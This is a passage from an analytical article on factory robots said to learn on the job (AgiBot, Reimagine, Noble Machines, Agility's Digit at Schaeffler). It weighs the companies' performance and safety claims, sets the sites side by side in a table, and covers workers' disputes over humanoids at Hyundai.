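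All this practice came before delivery to customers. Humanoid plans to run the same training loop at customers' sites, where a supervisor's intervention would count as a failure that the policy is trained to avoid. In an earlier factory trial, Humanoid's robot moved 60 totes an hour at Siemens' electronics plant in Erlangen, with a success rate above 90%, according to ChemXplore's *Siemens tests Humanoid HMND 01 powered by NVIDIA physical AI*. That trial relied on training in simulation, so it isn't evidence for learning on the job.

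AgiBot's 16-robot fleet study took place outside a customer's factory, but the company says it has used RL on a production line. In November 2025, it announced a pilot with Longcheer Technology, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (The Robot Report, 2025) relays the company's claim that robots learned new skills in "tens of minutes" and then completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation. The announcement calls the line "active" but also describes the conditions as "near-production", so it's unclear how much of the learning happened while the line was making products for sale.

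By April 2026, several AgiBot robots were working beside people on Longcheer's tablet lines, placing tablets in testing machines and sorting out the faulty ones. AGIBOT (2026) claims about 3,000 tablets a shift and a success rate above 99%, which allows up to 30 failures a shift. It also reports up to 310 tablets an hour and a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds. One robot handling one tablet per cycle would manage only about 190 an hour, so the higher figure must cover more than one robot or more than one tablet at a time.

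A Longcheer manager states in the same announcement that the robots met "all key targets". His statement is some evidence, since his company depends on the results, but it appeared in its supplier's press release. The announcement lists RL among the methods behind the system but gives no information on whether the policy still changes in production. The robots may well be running a fixed version trained during the pilot.

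Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, has made a similar claim about humanoid robots at the company's electric-car factory. Rzeczpospolita's *Strajk w fabrykach Hyundaia. Poszło o humanoidy. Związkowcy boją się dwunożnych robotów* reports that the robots succeeded 90% of the time when they started in March 2026, and 98% of the time at fitting nuts about four months later. Rerunning the March policy on the same job would show how much of the improvement came from learning.

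### Taught by the people who do the job

Reimagine Robotics, founded by former members of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team, comes closest to the apprenticeship model. Since it went public in August 2026, it has described a routine in which a worker shows the robot a task, watches it try, and corrects it on the spot.

The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes two sites where Reimagine's robots work. At a business that makes plastic parts to order, the robots tend the 3D printers at night, working the latches and controls and removing the print beds. Staff later taught them to help wash, cure and dry the parts. If that is accurate, it is the best sign that the method works without Reimagine's engineers. At the other site, three robots share a cell with people and take apart used hard drives to recover valuable materials.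 Reimagine says prototyping and testing a new behaviour there now takes about 10 minutes, down from about a day.

Ten minutes is long enough to find out whether an idea works but too short to show that a 20-second behaviour is reliable, because the behaviour could run only 30 times.

Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* attributes the same account to a media release, so the two articles don't independently confirm each other. Neither names the customers, gives a success rate, or explains what protects the people in the hard-drive cell. The printer job probably exposes few people to the robot at night, but there may also be nobody to correct it. In that case, staff teach the robot during the day and it works alone at night with whatever it has learned.

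When the Californian start-up Noble Machines announced its first delivery in March 2026, it claimed that its robots learn skills "in hours, not months" from spoken or written instructions, demonstrations and gestures. It gave no test results and no example of a skill learned that quickly. The company won't identify its first customer, according to heise online's *Robotics startup develops universal industrial robot in under two years*.

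A fuller account from NVIDIA, which supplies the start-up's chips and software, reads more like an argument for fixed versions. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot, called Moby, practise in parallel. People steer the real robot with virtual-reality equipment to record demonstrations, and engineers test the policies before deployment. Two of the robots have gone to a semiconductor facility to move materials. The account mentions adaptation "in hours" only as something industrial customers need. Nobody outside the start-up seems to have reported seeing an operator teach Moby a new task in an afternoon, though it may be possible.

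### Digit and its enclosure

The humanoid robot Digit, made by Agility Robotics, is a useful comparison because journalists have described its working conditions in more detail. Wilkins's *Factory Paying Human Worker to Watch Robot Worker All Day* summarises a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on the car-parts maker Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. Digit worked there eight hours a day while an Agility contractor watched. It worked inside a plexiglass enclosure because it couldn't detect people. Xiaomi's robots also worked behind plexiglass that month.

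Digit's job is simple. Wilkins describes it operating a stamping press, while Schaeffler's *Welcome aboard Robo* says it has loaded and unloaded a washing machine since early 2025. Agility developed its training method with NVIDIA's simulation software, and none of these accounts describes Digit learning from its work at the plant. The enclosure would make such learning fairly safe, because the wall would keep people out of reach if Digit tried a new way of swinging a basket. Yet the companies that advertise learning on the job rarely mention barriers.

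Agility expected Digit to be able to detect people by the end of 2026. In September, it unveiled Digit 5, a new model designed to work near people without barriers. Earlier models had to stay behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), so an older Digit at Cheraw would still need its enclosure. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that the first customers won't get Digit 5 until the first half of 2027, with general sales expected by the end of that year.

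Agility's Digit 5 uses enforced limits. It moves aside or waits when someone is some distance away, and it can sit down if the person comes very close, which lowers the risk of a collision. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, and the robot signals what it is about to do with lights and sounds. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, told journalists the company wanted something subtler than a robot that simply switches off. If the controller stays fixed, Agility could later change Digit's skills without changing how it protects people. Claims Journal cautions that legged robots are still riskier and less predictable around people than wheeled ones.

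Schaeffler plans to use many more humanoids, and at least some of them will train away from the production line. Since August 2026, a robot called AEON, from the Swedish company Hexagon, has practised in what Schaeffler calls a "Humanoid Gym" in Germany, where engineers check it before releasing it for factory work. The same investor article, *Schaeffler Aktie*, says robots from the company Humanoid should arrive at two German plants between December 2026 and June 2027, though it had no confirmation that any had started. In China, Schaeffler has put training and production on one site. *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training* (Monika, 2026) reports that six humanoids work on an assembly line there, doing jobs that include press-fitting parts. Press-fitting is close to what the gearbox arm does, so it would be useful to know whether those six keep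 learning on the line.

### The sites side by side

| Robot and job | Who or what teaches it | When it learns | What protects people | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimagine: tending printers, dismantling hard drives | Workers and process engineers | While staff are teaching it; no details for normal production | No details | Learn under a person who can take over |
| AgiBot: loading tablets into testers | Its own trials | In short sessions during the pilot; no details for normal production | No details | Learn by trial |
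| Humanoid: rings, bottles and totes | Demonstrations, then its own trials | Day and night for 3 to 5 days, before delivery | Yielding arms and a force stop, both meant mainly to protect the robot | Learn by trial, with an enforced limit |
| Noble Machines: moving materials | Simulation and demonstrations; operators too, by its own account | Mostly before deployment | No details | Release fixed versions |
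| Digit: moving parts at Schaeffler | Simulation | No sign of learning at the plant | Plexiglass enclosure and a contractor watching | Release fixed versions |

None of these robots clearly updates its policy during normal production the way the robots in AgiBot's fleet study did. The closest cases are AgiBot's pilot and Reimagine's hard-drive cell, where people adjust the work as it goes along. Physical Intelligence's robots, which learned to assemble boxes for a factory, changed policies only between batches of data. None of the companies describes learning a co-worker's preferences as a goal in itself, though a worker who corrects a Reimagine robot could presumably teach it some of her preferences.

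Reimagine, AgiBot, Humanoid and Noble Machines don't say in these announcements whether there were any injuries or near misses. AgiBot reports just over 140 hours of continuous operation on its tablet line. Even if nobody was injured in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every 47 hours, at 95% confidence. Agility has far more experience, with over 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites. If nobody was injured in those hours, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work, at the same confidence level. But earlier models of Agility's robot, Digit, had to work behind barriers, so even an injury-free record would be weak evidence that the robot is safe to stand next to.

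### What workers have said

In public, workers have mostly talked about jobs and pay. Doug Thompson, who has worked in manufacturing at the Cheraw plant for 14 years, told the Wall Street Journal that the drive for efficiency is "relentless" and "not going to stop". Entry-level jobs there start at $20 an hour. Agility puts Digit's current cost at $10 to $25 an hour and hopes to cut it to $2 to $3.

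The biggest dispute has been at Hyundai in South Korea. The carmaker owns Boston Dynamics and plans to put more than 25,000 of its Atlas humanoid robots into factories, starting in the US state of Georgia in 2028. In June 2026, Hyundai's union, which represents over 39,000 workers, voted to authorise a strike and demanded that no robot start work without a formal agreement. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% voted in favour, while Rzeczpospolita reports 86%, perhaps because one counts votes cast and the other counts all members.

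A partial strike followed in July, the first in the global car industry over humanoids, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids*. In August, more than 40,000 employees stopped work at three plants. Their demands, listed in 24 Chasa's *Голяма стачка в Hyundai*, were higher pay and bonuses, a later retirement age, and job guarantees as AI arrives. Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026) reports that the two sides settled that month. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026) reports that the US car workers' union has also warned that AI robots threaten jobs, and that it wants a share of the gains.

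These disputes are about whether to bring in robots at all, so they offer little evidence about working beside a robot whose behaviour changes. But learning makes the union's demand harder to satisfy. An agreement that lets the gearbox arm fit gears might not extend to fitting covers, a part of the worker's job that the arm could learn later. To have a real say, the union would need a right to be consulted about new skills as well as new robots.

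Workers' fears about their jobs could also affect how robots learn, since several of these methods need workers to teach the robot. Reimagine's chief executive, Jonathan Scholz, says his company isn't trying to take people out of the process, and that its robots depend on workers to show them where help is needed. That may be persuasive at a plastics business where the robots work through the night. The worker at the gearbox bench has a good reason to teach the arm to stay clear of her hands, but little reason to teach it the rest of her job if she expects it to replace her.
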